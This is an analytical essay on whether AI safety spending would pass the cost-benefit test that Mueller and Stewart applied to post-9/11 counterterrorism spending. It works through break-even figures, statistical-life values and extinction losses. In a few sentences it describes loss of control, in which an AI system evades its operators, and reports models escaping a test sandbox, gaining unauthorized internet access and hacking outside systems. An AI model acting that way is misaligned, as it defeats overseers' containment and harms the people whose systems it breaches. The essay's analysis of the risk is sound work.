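# Applying the cost-benefit test of counterterrorism spending to AI safety measures

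## The question and the ideas needed to follow it

Cost-benefit analysis is a way to judge whether a measure is worth having by comparing its costs with its likely benefits, both expressed in the same unit, usually money. American agencies use it routinely for nuclear power plants, pollution and aviation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States greatly increased its spending on domestic security, largely without doing this analysis. John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, a civil engineer, did it in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They estimated that the increase had cost more than $1 trillion over the decade and concluded that it had been excessive.

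Companies, governments and charities pay for research, tests and rules meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI, and some people want to slow the technology down. If a trillion dollars of counterterrorism spending failed a cost-benefit test, would AI safety measures pass it? This test, called the proportionality test here, compares what a protective measure costs with the harm it is likely to avert. It is unrelated to the legal doctrine of proportionality.

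### Why Mueller and Stewart thought the fear inflated

Mueller is professor emeritus at Ohio State University and a senior fellow at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington. The Mershon Center's *Vita and Bibliography of John Mueller* (2026) lists several books he wrote against what he regards as exaggerated dangers, including *Overblown* (2006), on terrorism, and *Atomic Obsession* (2010), on nuclear weapons. Stewart specializes in estimating how likely buildings and other structures are to fail. He was at the University of Newcastle in Australia when he and Mueller published their 2011 work, and has since moved to the University of Technology Sydney (UTS). UTS's *Outback explosive tests advance counter terrorism research* (2023) describes him blowing up three identical cars on a range in New South Wales to reproduce typical terrorist car bombs.

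Mueller and Stewart criticized officials for repeatedly asking whether Americans were safer. The answer was obviously yes, they argued, because even a single guard at one building makes people safer by some microscopic amount. They thought officials should ask whether the gain was worth the money, given that the chance of an attack was already very low.

Mueller and Stewart thought officials had engaged in threat inflation, which means presenting a danger as greater than the evidence supports. Soon after September 2001, intelligence estimates put as many as 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives inside the United States. By 2005, the FBI and other agencies had not found one true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country. In the years after the attacks, Muslim extremists killed some 200 to 300 people a year worldwide outside war zones, while about 320 people a year drowned in bathtubs in the United States alone.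 From the historical data, Mueller and Stewart estimated an American's chance of being killed by a terrorist at about one in 3.5 million a year.

An acceptable-risk threshold is a yearly chance of death below which regulators usually ask for no further protection. Mueller and Stewart took one in 100,000 as the point where a risk begins to look unacceptable. Deaths from terrorism in the United States would have had to rise thirty-five-fold to reach that level.

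Mueller and Stewart accepted that a yearly average of past deaths cannot rule out a new and much worse kind of attack, but they argued that anyone who expects terrorists to become far more destructive has to explain why. They attributed the spending to what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein named probability neglect, the habit of focusing on how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how unlikely it is.

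### The terms of the test

One invented example illustrates most of the ideas. A town is considering a flood wall. A flood would do $200 million of damage, and the chance of one in any year is 2 percent. Expected value is the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability, so without the wall the town's expected loss from flooding is $4 million a year.

The wall would not hold back every flood. Suppose it removes 75 percent of the risk. That share, counted beyond whatever protection the town already has, is the risk reduction. The benefit of the wall is then the expected harm averted:

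expected harm averted = probability of the harmful event × loss if it happens × risk reduction

For the town this comes to 0.02 × $200 million × 0.75, or $3 million a year. A wall passes the test if it costs less than that. Mueller and Stewart multiply the same three terms and call the result the benefit.

Because the terms are multiplied, a probability of zero makes the benefit zero. The Department of Homeland Security often added scores instead. It scored a possible target out of 80 for its vulnerability and the consequences of an attack, and out of 20 for the likelihood of an attack, then added the two. A target nobody would ever attack could still score 80 and qualify for protection.

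Often nobody knows the probability. An analyst can then turn the formula round and work out how likely the event must be, without the measure, for the benefit to equal the cost. This is the break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (loss if it happens × risk reduction)

The $2 million wall breaks even if the chance of a flood is about 1.3 percent a year, or one flood in 75 years. The town council may feel able to judge whether floods come more often than that, even without a good estimate of the risk. When a measure is very expensive and the loss fairly small, the break-even point is given as a number of events per year. Mueller and Stewart's best-known figure, for example, is that the extra security spending would have had to stop 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010 to break even.

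The test must also count deaths, which regulators do using the value of a statistical life. This value is based on what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and is not a judgment of what any particular person is worth. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death. The federal government generally uses that figure, according to Gilson (2026), who writes about the work of the Stanford economist Charles Jones. Jones applies it to a larger risk, calculating that avoiding a 1 percent chance of one person's death is worth $100,000, which is more than annual American output per person, about $86,000. But a value based on small risks may not hold for a 1 percent risk that everyone faces at once, because people cannot pay more than they have.

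Cost per life saved is the yearly cost of a measure divided by the number of deaths it is estimated to prevent in a year. Calculating it does not require putting a price on a life. In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), the book-length version of their argument, Mueller and Stewart calculated that the extra $75 billion a year in homeland security spending would have had to save nearly 11,500 lives a year to be cost-effective. Even at that number, each life saved would have cost about $6.5 million.

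A figure like that means little until it is compared with the alternatives. Opportunity cost is the good the same money or time would have done elsewhere. Mueller and Stewart cite a group of experts, assembled by Bjørn Lomborg, who estimated that $2 billion spent on immunization and nutrition programs could save more than 1.5 million lives, or one life for roughly $1,300. Most of those lives would be outside the United States, as Mueller and Stewart acknowledge, and a homeland security budget exists to protect Americans. Their point still holds within the United States, though in a weaker form. They list smoke alarms, seat belts and vaccination among the cheaper ways to prevent deaths there.

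### AI safety measures and the harms they address

An AI safety measure, for the purposes of the test, is any spending, rule or delay meant to reduce serious harm from advanced AI. There are five main kinds:

- Research looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to find out what is going on inside them.
- Testing checks what a system can do, and what it tends to do, before and after its release.
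- Safeguards are protections built into a system or placed around it, such as training it to refuse requests for help with weapons, or monitoring what it does.
- Disclosure laws oblige developers to publish their safety plans or to report serious incidents.
- Delays hold back the training or release of a system until some condition is met, or for a fixed time.

These measures have very different kinds of costs. Research requires spending on salaries and computing power. A disclosure law costs the government little and puts most of the expense on companies. The main loss from a delay is the benefits the delayed system would have provided in the meantime.

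The worst harm considered here is an AI catastrophe, an event caused by AI systems or their misuse that kills very many people. An AI catastrophe is extinction-level if it could kill everyone. It can happen in two ways, and the difference between them affects every term of the cost-benefit test.

One risk is that people will misuse AI. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) gives the example of someone who uses an AI model to design an extremely lethal virus that causes no symptoms for three weeks. He suggests that nuclear weapons have been manageable because so few people have them. The worry is that AI might give comparable power to anyone with a computer.

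The other route is loss of control, in which an AI system itself does the damage, against the wishes of the people who built it or use it. Jones compares this to the arrival of a superintelligent alien, which could wipe people out without malice. Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell made the same distinction in 2014, in a passage quoted in Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*. They wrote that the impact of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all."

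Misuse of AI resembles terrorism, the problem Mueller and Stewart studied. It involves human attackers, whose numbers, skill and past behavior analysts can examine, and an AI safeguard makes an attack harder, much as a locked door does. Loss of control involves no such attacker. A filter that blocks questions about viruses may greatly reduce the risk of misuse but do nothing to stop a system that evades its operators, so a claim that a measure "reduces AI risk by 10 percent" is incomplete unless it specifies which risk.

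### What Mueller has written about AI

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, an essay posted online in September, Mueller (2026) discusses the claim that AI has a 10 percent chance of wiping out humanity in the next decade. He calls such concerns extravagant and "hardly new," and lists earlier predictions of catastrophe. After the First World War, a British prime minister declared that the next war would wipe out European civilization. After the Second, H. G. Wells thought the end of everything was close at hand. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau thought the world was moving inescapably toward nuclear war.

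These failed forecasts give readers good reason to discount confident predictions of doom, since intelligent and well-placed people have repeatedly been certain of disasters that did not come. They are weaker evidence about AI, because most of them concerned war and failed for reasons specific to the history of war. The list also could never include a correct forecast of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it.

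Neither Mueller nor Stewart appears to have published a calculation that applies their test to AI safety measures. Mueller's closest earlier work is a 2022 Cato Institute essay on digital threats. *Cyber Delusion* compares an estimated $172 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2017 with $2.6 trillion for personal and property crime in the United States. This is his usual method, and it requires data on past losses. Their forthcoming joint chapter is about domestic terrorism. The calculations for AI below therefore either come from other people, chiefly economists such as Jones, or extend Mueller and Stewart's formula to figures they never used. The latter are labeled "extension".

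The author of the counterterrorism test shares a surname with Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet policy at Georgia Tech who is more prominent in the debate about AI. Milton Mueller argues that fears of human extinction rest on mistaken ideas about machine intelligence, as the Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper?* (2024) reports. He questions whether the danger is coherent at all.

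### Where the two cases differ

Terrorism has a long record of attacks and deaths, which researchers can count and insurers can use to price policies. In 2009 the median premium for terrorism insurance on a $303 million property was $9,541 a year, from which Mueller and Stewart inferred a yearly chance of attack below one in 30,000. AI catastrophe has no such record, though there have been incidents. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, gained unauthorized access to the internet and hacked into outside systems. CNAS, a Washington think tank, described this as the first publicly known case of its kind. But the incident was far from mass death, and nobody can use it to estimate the yearly frequency of a catastrophe. A skeptic may reply that the absence of any catastrophe so far is itself a record, and that the burden of proof should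 fall where Mueller and Stewart put it for terrorism. The counterargument is that the systems in use during those years were weaker than the ones people are worried about.

The worst losses from AI are also far larger. Mueller and Stewart put the cost of the September 2001 attacks at about $200 billion and took as their extreme case a nuclear explosion in a crowded part of New York, at up to $5 trillion. If we extend their method to AI and value each life at $10 million, a catastrophe that killed 500,000 people would match that extreme case before counting property damage. Losses of this kind have what statisticians call a fat tail, meaning that rare, enormous events account for much of the total harm, so an average of ordinary years is a poor guide to the danger. Jones concludes that even a 1 percent risk warrants very large spending, at least 1 percent of American GDP in his modeling. Critics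 can reply with a point from the security analyst Bruce Schneier, whom Mueller and Stewart quote with approval, that worst-case thinking means imagining the worst outcome and "then acting as if it were a certainty." Mueller and Stewart thought the formula still holds when the loss is huge and the probability tiny, and that the trouble lies in how people use the answer.

Finally, the AI industry, unlike terrorism, produces things people want. The activity that creates the danger also promises medical advances and faster economic growth. In Stanford Graduate School of Business' *At What Point Do We Decide AI's Risks Outweigh Its Promise?* (2024), Jones says that growth of 10 percent a year would leave everyone "as rich as Bill Gates," though he also calls investment in reducing the risk of disaster really valuable. If a safety rule delays a medical treatment by a year, that delay counts as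 a cost in the test, just as the side effects of airport screening do. Mueller and Stewart counted $10 billion a year in passengers' lost time and some 500 extra road deaths a year among travelers who drove to avoid screening. The size of the cost depends on the safety measure, since publishing a safety plan delays very little, while a one-year halt to development gives up a year of whatever benefits AI would have brought.

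## How the test was applied to spending after 9/11

Mueller and Stewart applied the proportionality test to the whole increase in domestic security spending after 9/11. They published their first estimate in 2008, the best-known version in 2011 and a revision in 2014. They changed some of the inputs each time but always concluded that the increase had cost far more than the harm it could plausibly have averted. Comparing the versions is a good way to find out which inputs that conclusion depends on.

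### The 2011 calculation

Mueller and Stewart first estimated the cost. By 2009, federal homeland security spending was $50 billion a year higher than in 2001, after adjusting for inflation. They added $15 billion for intelligence work on domestic threats and $10 billion for state and local governments, for a total of $75 billion a year. They left out private companies' spending on security ($10 billion a year), the economic output lost to security regulations (at least $30 billion), and the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan ($150 billion in 2009 alone). They deliberately kept the estimate low because spending that fails the test at $75 billion would fail by more at its full cost.

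Nobody had measured the risk reduction, so the analysis assumed that all security combined removed 95 percent of the risk of terrorism. It attributed 50 percentage points of that reduction to measures that existed before September 2001 and to the public's alertness afterward, and the remaining 45 to the new spending.

They thought this split favored the new spending. Crediting the new money with 45 points means assuming that it removed nine-tenths of the risk the older measures had left. Governments usually take cheap and effective measures first, just as a highway department puts up a warning sign at a dangerous bend before it rebuilds the road. Passengers and crew overpowered the men who tried to blow up airliners with a shoe bomb in 2001 and an underwear bomb in 2009, and a street vendor reported the smoking car in Times Square in 2010. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy commissioner for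 counterterrorism in New York City, wrote that the "big wins had little to do with the new programs."

For the loss, they took $100 million as a high estimate for a small successful attack, such as the Times Square bombing would have been. The break-even formula then gives:

$75 billion ÷ ($100 million × 0.45) = 1,667 attacks a year

In 2011, Mueller and Stewart described 1,667 attacks a year, or more than four a day, as the number the new spending would have to stop. This overstates what their arithmetic requires, because 1,667 is the number of attacks that would have to occur if the country had no protection at all. The new spending has to stop 45 percent of them, or 750 a year, while the older measures stop most of the rest. *Responsible Counterterrorism Policy* (Mueller and Stewart 2014) uses this smaller number, expressed as two attacks a day. The smaller number is also more robust,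 since it is the cost divided by the loss from one attack and doesn't depend on the risk reduction the analyst assumes.

The break-even number falls as the loss from each attack rises. The table gives the figures from 2011 and those from 2014, which are based on an assumed risk reduction of 50 percent. The last column is the cost divided by the loss.

| Loss from one attack | Comparable event | Break-even frequency, 2011 | Break-even frequency, 2014 | Attacks the new spending must itself stop |
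|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | Fort Hood shooting, 2009 | 1,667 a year | 1,500 a year | 750 a year |
| $500 million | Boston Marathon bombing, 2013 | – | 300 a year | 150 a year |
| $1 billion | – | 167 a year | – | 75 a year |
| $5 billion | London bombings, 2005 | 33 a year | 30 a year | 15 a year |
| $200 billion | 9/11 | about 1 a year | 3 in 4 years | 3 in 8 years |
| $1 trillion | Nuclear bomb at a port | 1 in 6 years | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 13 years |
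| $5 trillion | Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | 1 in 30 years | 1 in 33 years | 1 in 67 years |

If the country faced one attack a year on the scale of the London bombings, each dollar of new spending would bring three cents of benefit. For the spending to break even, an attack like 9/11 would have to happen about once a year, and only one has ever happened. Only the table's nuclear rows give break-even frequencies that a reasonable person might believe.

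### A higher price for the same bomb

Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, repeated the calculation with a much higher estimate of the damage from a small bomb. The Boston Marathon bombing of 2013 killed three people, but the hunt for the bombers lasted nearly four days, travelers canceled trips and many businesses closed. Boston's economy produces close to $1 billion a day, so losing even 5 or 10 percent of that for several days costs a lot. They put the total damage at around $500 million and gave the Times Square bomb roughly the same value. They also raised the risk reduction from the new spending to 50 percent and lowered the reduction from older measures to 45 percent. The break-even number fell from 1,667 attacks a year to 300, of which the new spending would have to stop 150.

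Their other paper of that year still used the figure of 1,667 attacks, which gave a price of $100 million. The same two people had therefore valued the same unexploded bomb at two prices within a few months, one five times the other. This difference does not change the verdict. In the twelve years after 9/11, 54 cases came to light in which Islamist terrorists planned or committed violence in the United States, or four to five a year. Some of the plans were as small as setting off a grenade in a trash bin at a mall. Even if every plot had done as much damage as the Boston bombing, the total would have been about a thirtieth of what the new spending had to prevent.

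The same arithmetic gives a different answer for the FBI, whose counterterrorism work cost close to $3 billion a year. Mueller and Stewart assumed that the bureau removed 90 percent of the risk. On that assumption, the spending would break even if the country faced six or seven Boston-size attacks a year, or one attack like 9/11 every 60 years. If the FBI removed only 50 percent of the risk, it would take an attack like 9/11 about every 33 years to break even. They accepted that some people would find one 9/11 in 60 years plausible enough to justify the money, but noted that others would call 9/11 an aberration because it did seven times as much human damage as any other terrorist attack in history.

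Mueller and Stewart found that ordinary policing also does well on this test. The Los Angeles Police Department had a budget of $1.3 billion, which it would justify by saving about 185 lives a year, valued at $7 million each. The city had some 300 homicides a year and about as many deaths in car accidents. They thought it plausible that both numbers would be far higher without the police, whose budget also covers work such as catching burglars and directing traffic.

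Protective spending can pass the test, and the result for total spending does not show whether each measure was worth its cost. Within aviation security, the test indicated that stronger cockpit doors were probably worth their cost and air marshals were not. A similar calculation for all government and company spending on AI safety would leave open which research, tests or rules deserved the money.

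### The price of each life saved

Stewart and Mueller (2008), in *Assessing the Costs and Benefits of United States Homeland Security Spending*, had used a simpler method, cost per life saved. Their cost figure was $32.1 billion a year, the rise in federal homeland security spending between 2001 and 2007 after inflation. The number of lives was much harder to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the spending. They made three estimates:

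- Their best estimate was 52 lives a year. Terrorism killed an average of 104 people a year in the United States from 1970 to 2001, counting both 9/11 and the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and they assumed that the new spending had cut this in half.
- A more generous estimate was 104 lives a year, on the assumption that the spending had eliminated terrorism in the country.
- The upper bound was 500 lives a year, as if the spending had prevented one attack on the scale of 9/11 in six years.

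The cost per life saved is $617 million, $309 million and $64 million respectively. American regulators usually aim for $1 million to $10 million. To reach even the top of that range, the spending would have had to save about 3,200 lives a year, more than died on 9/11.

As a check on the upper bound, they listed nine plots that American authorities claimed to have foiled and estimated how many people each would have killed. They allowed 500 deaths for a plan to blow up the jet fuel lines at Kennedy Airport and 100 for one to destroy the Brooklyn Bridge. The total was 1,500 over six years, or 250 a year. Some of these lives should not have been counted, since passengers and flight attendants, rather than the authorities, stopped the shoe bomber.

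Regulators do not always keep to the norm of $1 million to $10 million. In 1995 dollars, federal rules on seat belts and air bags cost about $100,000 per life saved, but the 1989 ban on asbestos cost more than $130 million. A defender of homeland security spending could therefore argue that $64 million is within the range the government already pays. Stewart and Mueller attribute the expensive rules to public dread, lobbying and poor coordination between agencies, and they point to cheaper ways of saving lives. For example, spending $178 million a year on smoke alarms would save about 890 people.

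A more serious weakness is that they left out attacks with nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. They reasoned that most of the work against such weapons is policing and control of dangerous materials, much of it abroad, and so fell outside the budget they were testing. That is a fair description of the budget, but the calculation therefore excludes the only attacks that could have changed the answer.

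### Whether low deaths prove that security works

These calculations treat the small number of attacks as evidence that the threat was small, but the attacks may have been few because the security worked. Dick Cheney, vice president at the time of 9/11, said in 2009 that the measures taken since then had saved perhaps hundreds of thousands of lives.

In *Terrorism and Bathtubs* (2018), Mueller and Stewart counted 124 plots by Islamist extremists to commit terrorism in the United States between 9/11 and the end of 2017. The plotters carried out 27 in some form and killed people in ten, for an average of six deaths a year. The authorities broke up the other 97. Most of the people involved were naive, badly organized and hardly able to obtain weapons, and some had help from FBI infiltrators. Mueller and Stewart thought that if the authorities had left them alone, the toll might have risen to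 12 deaths a year, or perhaps 18.

That estimate is a judgment from reading case files, and another reader might double or triple it, but the gap is too wide for that to change the conclusion. By 2018, they put total spending on domestic counterterrorism, including what the country already spent before 9/11, at $115 billion a year. To break even, that spending would have to stop 230 attacks the size of the Boston Marathon bombing every year, and the record contained 97 foiled plots of any size in sixteen years.

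Britain offers a rough comparison with the United States. It spends proportionately much less than half as much on homeland security, although its domestic threat may well be greater. By Mueller and Stewart's count, the yearly risk of dying from terrorism from 2002 to 2016 was one in 11.8 million in Britain and one in 39 million in the United States. At the British rate, about 26 Americans a year would have died instead of 8. Even if American security measures account for the whole difference, they saved fewer than 20 lives a year.

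Officials often say they have stopped other plots that they cannot disclose. Dana Priest, a reporter at the *Washington Post*, asked counterterrorism agencies for examples, even in general terms, and received none. Marc Sageman, a former intelligence officer who had access to the classified record, said he had seen no significant plot that the government had disrupted and kept quiet. Testimony and a lack of examples cannot rule out a few secret successes. But to justify the new spending, the agencies would have had to stop 150 Boston-size attacks a year, which means hiding about 1,800 foiled attacks over twelve years while publicizing much smaller cases.

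Mueller and Stewart were less convincing about deterrence. They argued that anyone determined to kill people can find an unguarded target, so security cannot explain why there are so few attacks. Yet they accepted that security has probably kept terrorists away from military bases and aviation. The 9/11 hijackings did about 2,000 times as much damage as a typical small attack, so a measure that pushes attackers from airliners to shopping malls may prevent enormous harm even if the number of attacks stays the same. This supports inexpensive aviation measures more than it supports the whole $75 billion.

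They also asked why there were so few plots in the first months after 9/11, before most of the new security was working. The lack of plots in those months is better evidence that the threat was small, though the police and the public were unusually alert then and the war in Afghanistan may have disrupted al-Qaeda. They answered the objection that the police catch only incompetent terrorists by saying that the clever ones had had more than a decade to act.

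The same dispute will arise over any AI safety measure that appears to succeed. Mueller and Stewart could examine foiled plots as well as the absence of disaster. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a record of near misses, detailed enough to show how much harm each would have done and what stopped it.

### The costs of fear

Terrorism frightens people far more than bathtub accidents do, and fear can cause economic damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Mueller and Stewart replied that their loss figures already include this damage. Of the $500 million they allow for the Boston bombing, only about $25 million is for the three deaths. For the London bombings, which killed 52 people, deaths account for $400 million out of $5 billion. A study for the Department of Homeland Security proposed doubling the value of a statistical life for deaths from terrorism because people dread them more,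 but the indirect costs in Mueller and Stewart's estimates add much more than doubling would.

They also doubted that the fear had changed behavior much. Since 2002, about a quarter of Americans have told pollsters that terrorism permanently changed the way they live. But movie ticket sales rose from 1.42 billion in 2000 to 1.64 billion in 2002, and domestic leisure travel rose as well. In Orlando, where a gunman killed 49 people at a nightclub in 2016, hotel occupancy in early 2017 was slightly higher than a year before. Air travel is the main exception, since it took more than three years to recover after 9/11. The evidence is good for ordinary attacks but weaker for very large ones, because only one very large attack has occurred.

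The government's own reaction is the hardest cost to account for. The attacks of 9/11 helped push the United States into two long wars, which the $200 billion loss figure does not include. Mueller and Stewart acknowledged that an attack leading to a war as expensive as the one in Iraq would cost roughly as much as the $5 trillion nuclear bomb. The entire $75 billion increase would then break even if the country faced one such attack every 30 years. An official in 2002 who expected the country to react to another 9/11 as it had to the first could have defended the spending on these grounds.

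They answered that the government should avoid overreacting, which they called by far the most cost-effective counterterrorism measure. They gave examples of restraint that did leaders no political harm. After a bombing in Lebanon killed 241 Americans in 1983, Ronald Reagan eventually withdrew the troops and easily won reelection. This is good advice for a president but a weak reply to the objection. The head of a security agency cannot control how a future president will respond, so they have to count a costly response as part of the loss. The attacks in these examples were also much smaller than 9/11, so they are little guide to how the country would react to another attack of that size.

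### Why officials did not run the test

The 9/11 Commission asked the government in 2004 to weigh the risks and cost-effectiveness of its security measures. Mueller and Stewart could find only one published estimate by the Department of Homeland Security of how much any measure reduced risk. When Congress's auditors requested a full cost-benefit study of scanning every shipping container bound for the United States, the department agreed that it would be useful but said the work "would place significant burdens on agency resources." Mueller and Stewart thought a few skilled analysts could have done it within a year. They suspected that officials preferred not to know the answer, and described five habits of probability neglect that helped them avoid it:

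- Officials concentrate on the worst case. They talk about a nuclear explosion in Manhattan but spend most of the money on much smaller threats, such as amateurs with homemade bombs.
- They add scores for likelihood and consequences when they should multiply them, as the department did when it rated possible targets.
- They rank risks without measuring them. New York is more likely than Columbus, Ohio, to suffer a terrorist attack. It is also more likely to suffer a tsunami, but that alone is no reason to pay for tsunami defenses.
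- They exaggerate the importance of targets. Nearly half of federal homeland security spending went to protecting "critical infrastructure" and "key resources," which included many sites whose loss would be only a minor inconvenience.
- They exaggerate the abilities of terrorists. The department's 2009 plan for protecting infrastructure had two paragraphs on the adversary, with adjectives such as "relentless" and "patient." Sageman estimated that the core of al-Qaeda had fewer than 150 members.

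"Probability neglect" is a loose name for the whole list, since exaggerating a target's importance overstates the loss from an attack rather than the probability of one. In every case, though, the official has a reason to spend but no figure to compare with the cost.

Congress also asked for an outside assessment of the department's methods. A National Research Council committee examined six of the department's models and processes for its *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010). The committee judged the models for floods, earthquakes and hurricanes to be near the state of the art, but found no other risk analysis method at the department yet adequate for supporting decisions. It wrote that "only low confidence" was appropriate for most of the department's risk analyses until the department corrected the problems.

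The Department of Homeland Security showed a National Research Council committee a hypothetical example in which better security at sites in downtown Chicago raised an index from 52.48 to 68.78. The department described this as a "31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability." The committee could not tell whether that meant fewer expected deaths, smaller expected losses or something else, and pointed out that an error of 20 percent in each number could reverse their order. Officials had also commissioned a large study of a possible earthquake in the central United States but could not explain what decision it would inform.

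Mueller and Stewart cite this review against the department, but one of its criticisms also applies to them because they, like the department, multiply fixed numbers together. The department often calculated risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences. The National Research Council committee wrote that this simple formula "should not be used" for terrorism when the three terms depend on one another, as they often do. Unlike a flood, a terrorist may look for the weakest point, so strengthening one target can raise the probability of an attack on another.

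The criticism that terrorists adapt to defenses applies most strongly to calculations about a single building. It matters much less for a national total, which includes an attack even if it moves from one city to another. Break-even analysis also avoids having to predict what terrorists will do. But a fixed risk reduction of 45 percent does not account for attackers who would become more ambitious if the government relaxed its defenses. People who misuse AI can also adapt, for instance by switching to a different model when one refuses to help them.

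In *Counter-terrorism and the Limits of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a post on the law blog Opinio Juris, the writer complains more broadly that this kind of analysis is "relentlessly tactical." It moves from one feared event to the next and treats the enemy like a lightning strike, leaving no room for a strategy to get ahead of the other side. This criticism fits airport screening better than it fits Mueller and Stewart's work, since they tested the entire domestic budget at once and gave a favorable result to the FBI, which pursues plotters. The writer has a point about measures meant to destroy an organization. Their main benefit is preventing attacks the group would have attempted over many years, which is hard to express as a yearly probability.

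### Paying for protection against the right threat

The 2011 verdict depends on a seriously disputed probability only in the nuclear case. By Mueller and Stewart's figures, the $75 billion a year breaks even if, without the security, the chance of a nuclear attack costing $5 trillion would be about 3.3 percent a year. At 1 percent the country loses $53 billion a year, and at 5 percent it gains $38 billion. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the yearly chance of a nuclear explosion in an American or European city at 20 percent, so the break-even figure was well within the range of expert opinion.

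Mueller and Stewart thought nuclear terrorism was very unlikely, but argued that anyone who considers it dangerously likely should pay for measures specifically against it. They suggested international agreements to keep track of nuclear material, and sting operations to catch people trying to trade it. Spending tens of billions of dollars a year on general protection would do little to stop an atomic bomb.

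The table generously assumes that the new spending removed 45 percent of every kind of risk, including nuclear risk. Guards at office buildings and scanners for airline passengers cannot have reduced nuclear risk that much. If the spending removed only 1 percent of it, the spending would break even only if three $5 trillion attacks would otherwise occur every two years.

The same reasoning applies to AI safety measures, where the worst case is even larger. A rule that mainly prevents fraud or minor accidents may be worth having, but its benefit should be calculated from the fraud and accidents it prevents, not from the possible deaths of billions of people.

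## How the size of the loss changes the result

The cost-benefit result for counterterrorism spending depends on the fact that most terrorist attacks do little damage. Mueller and Stewart note that the vast majority kill nobody. In the decade after 9/11, a successful attack by al-Qaeda or its imitators outside a war zone generally destroyed less than $1 million of property and killed few people, for a total loss in the tens of millions of dollars. Even if a $100 million attack had been certain every year, the new security would have produced a benefit of $45 million at a cost of $75 billion.

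The worst losses people fear from AI are millions of times larger than the loss from a car bomb, and the break-even probability falls in proportion.

### From a car bomb to human extinction

A deliberately narrow estimate of the loss from human extinction counts only American lives. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million each, their lives come to $3.4 quadrillion, or $3,400 trillion, which is 680 times what Mueller and Stewart allowed for a nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal. If the same $75 billion a year removed 45 percent of the risk of extinction, the break-even probability would be:

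$75 billion ÷ ($3.4 quadrillion × 0.45) = about 1 in 20,000 a year

Keeping the spending at $75 billion isolates the effect of the loss, though that figure is not an estimate of what AI safety costs. If the spending removed only 1 percent of the extinction risk, the break-even probability would rise to about 1 in 450 a year.

The table gives the break-even frequency for a range of losses. The rows on cyber incidents, pandemics and extinction extend Mueller and Stewart's method.

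| Event | Loss | Break-even if spending removes 45% of the risk | Break-even if it removes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small terrorist bomb | $100 million | 1,667 a year | 75,000 a year |
| 9/11, or an equally costly cyber incident | $200 billion | 5 in 6 years | about 38 a year |
| Nuclear bomb at Grand Central Terminal | $5 trillion | 1 in 30 years | 3 in 2 years |
| Pandemic on the scale of Covid-19 | $16 trillion | 1 in 96 years | about 1 in 2 years |
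| Extinction, counting American lives only | $3.4 quadrillion | 1 in 20,000 years | 1 in 450 years |
| Extinction, counting all 8 billion lives | $80 quadrillion | 1 in 480,000 years | 1 in 11,000 years |

The $200 billion loss for a cyber incident is an assumption, slightly more than the $172 billion that Mueller's essay on digital threats gives for cybercrime losses in 2017. Even if a $75 billion program reduced the risk by 45 percent, AI would have to cause five such incidents every six years for the program to break even. Mueller and Stewart's verdict therefore also applies to AI harms of this size, and the program would be very hard to defend.

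The pandemic figure is an estimate by the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers of what Covid-19 cost the United States. Shulman and Thornley cite it in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, where they argue for much higher spending against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. The estimate assumed 625,000 American deaths, about half the number since confirmed, so it may be too low. Pandemics this bad have occurred about once a century. For the spending to be justified, people misusing AI would have to cause additional ones about that often. Many people will doubt that, but it is far easier to believe than 1,667 car bombs a year.

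### Whether extinction can have a price

Three objections apply to the $3.4 quadrillion figure. The value of a statistical life is estimated from small risks to individuals, typically around 1 in 10,000 a year. Much of the evidence is about wages. *Valuing the Risk of Death from Terrorist Attacks* (Robinson, Hammitt and colleagues, 2010) explains that economists compare the pay of workers who face different risks of dying on the job. The extra pay a roofer accepts for a slightly higher risk does not show what sum would make certain death acceptable, and for most people no sum would. Even when death is far from certain, the amount people will pay to avoid a risk rises more slowly than the risk. The Cato Institute cites a calculation by James Hammitt in which a person gives up $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, but only $9,210 to avoid a risk ten times as large.

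A society also cannot pay more than it has, and $3.4 quadrillion is more than a century of American output. Finally, economists often defend cost-benefit analysis by arguing that the people who gain from a project could compensate those who lose, but after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation.

The objections about small risks and limited wealth have less force when the probability is low, because nobody then has to pay the full $3.4 quadrillion. At the break-even point, the $75 billion costs each American about $220 a year and removes a risk of death of about 1 in 45,000. Workers make similar trades when they choose between jobs. The compensation objection applies to every fatal accident, since the dead cannot be compensated. Regulators avoid the problem by measuring what living people would give up beforehand to be safer.

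Multiplying one person's value by the whole population probably understates the loss from extinction. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economic study of how the two kinds of risk affect people's choices, points out that people who care about more than themselves can partly offset their own mortality by having children. Extinction removes that offset. Surveys about ordinary disasters give little support for a higher value, however. In a British survey of 225 people, which Robinson and colleagues describe, respondents hardly valued a life more when many people would die at once. That is weak evidence about extinction, because the accidents in such surveys are all far smaller.

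### The economists' repair

Economists deal with limited wealth through the declining marginal utility of consumption, which means that each further dollar hurts more to give up than the one before. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, used this idea to work out how much of one year's consumption a society would give up to avoid the deaths from the pandemic. Their simple formula leaves the effect out:

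share of a year's consumption = added risk of death × value of a year of life × years of life lost

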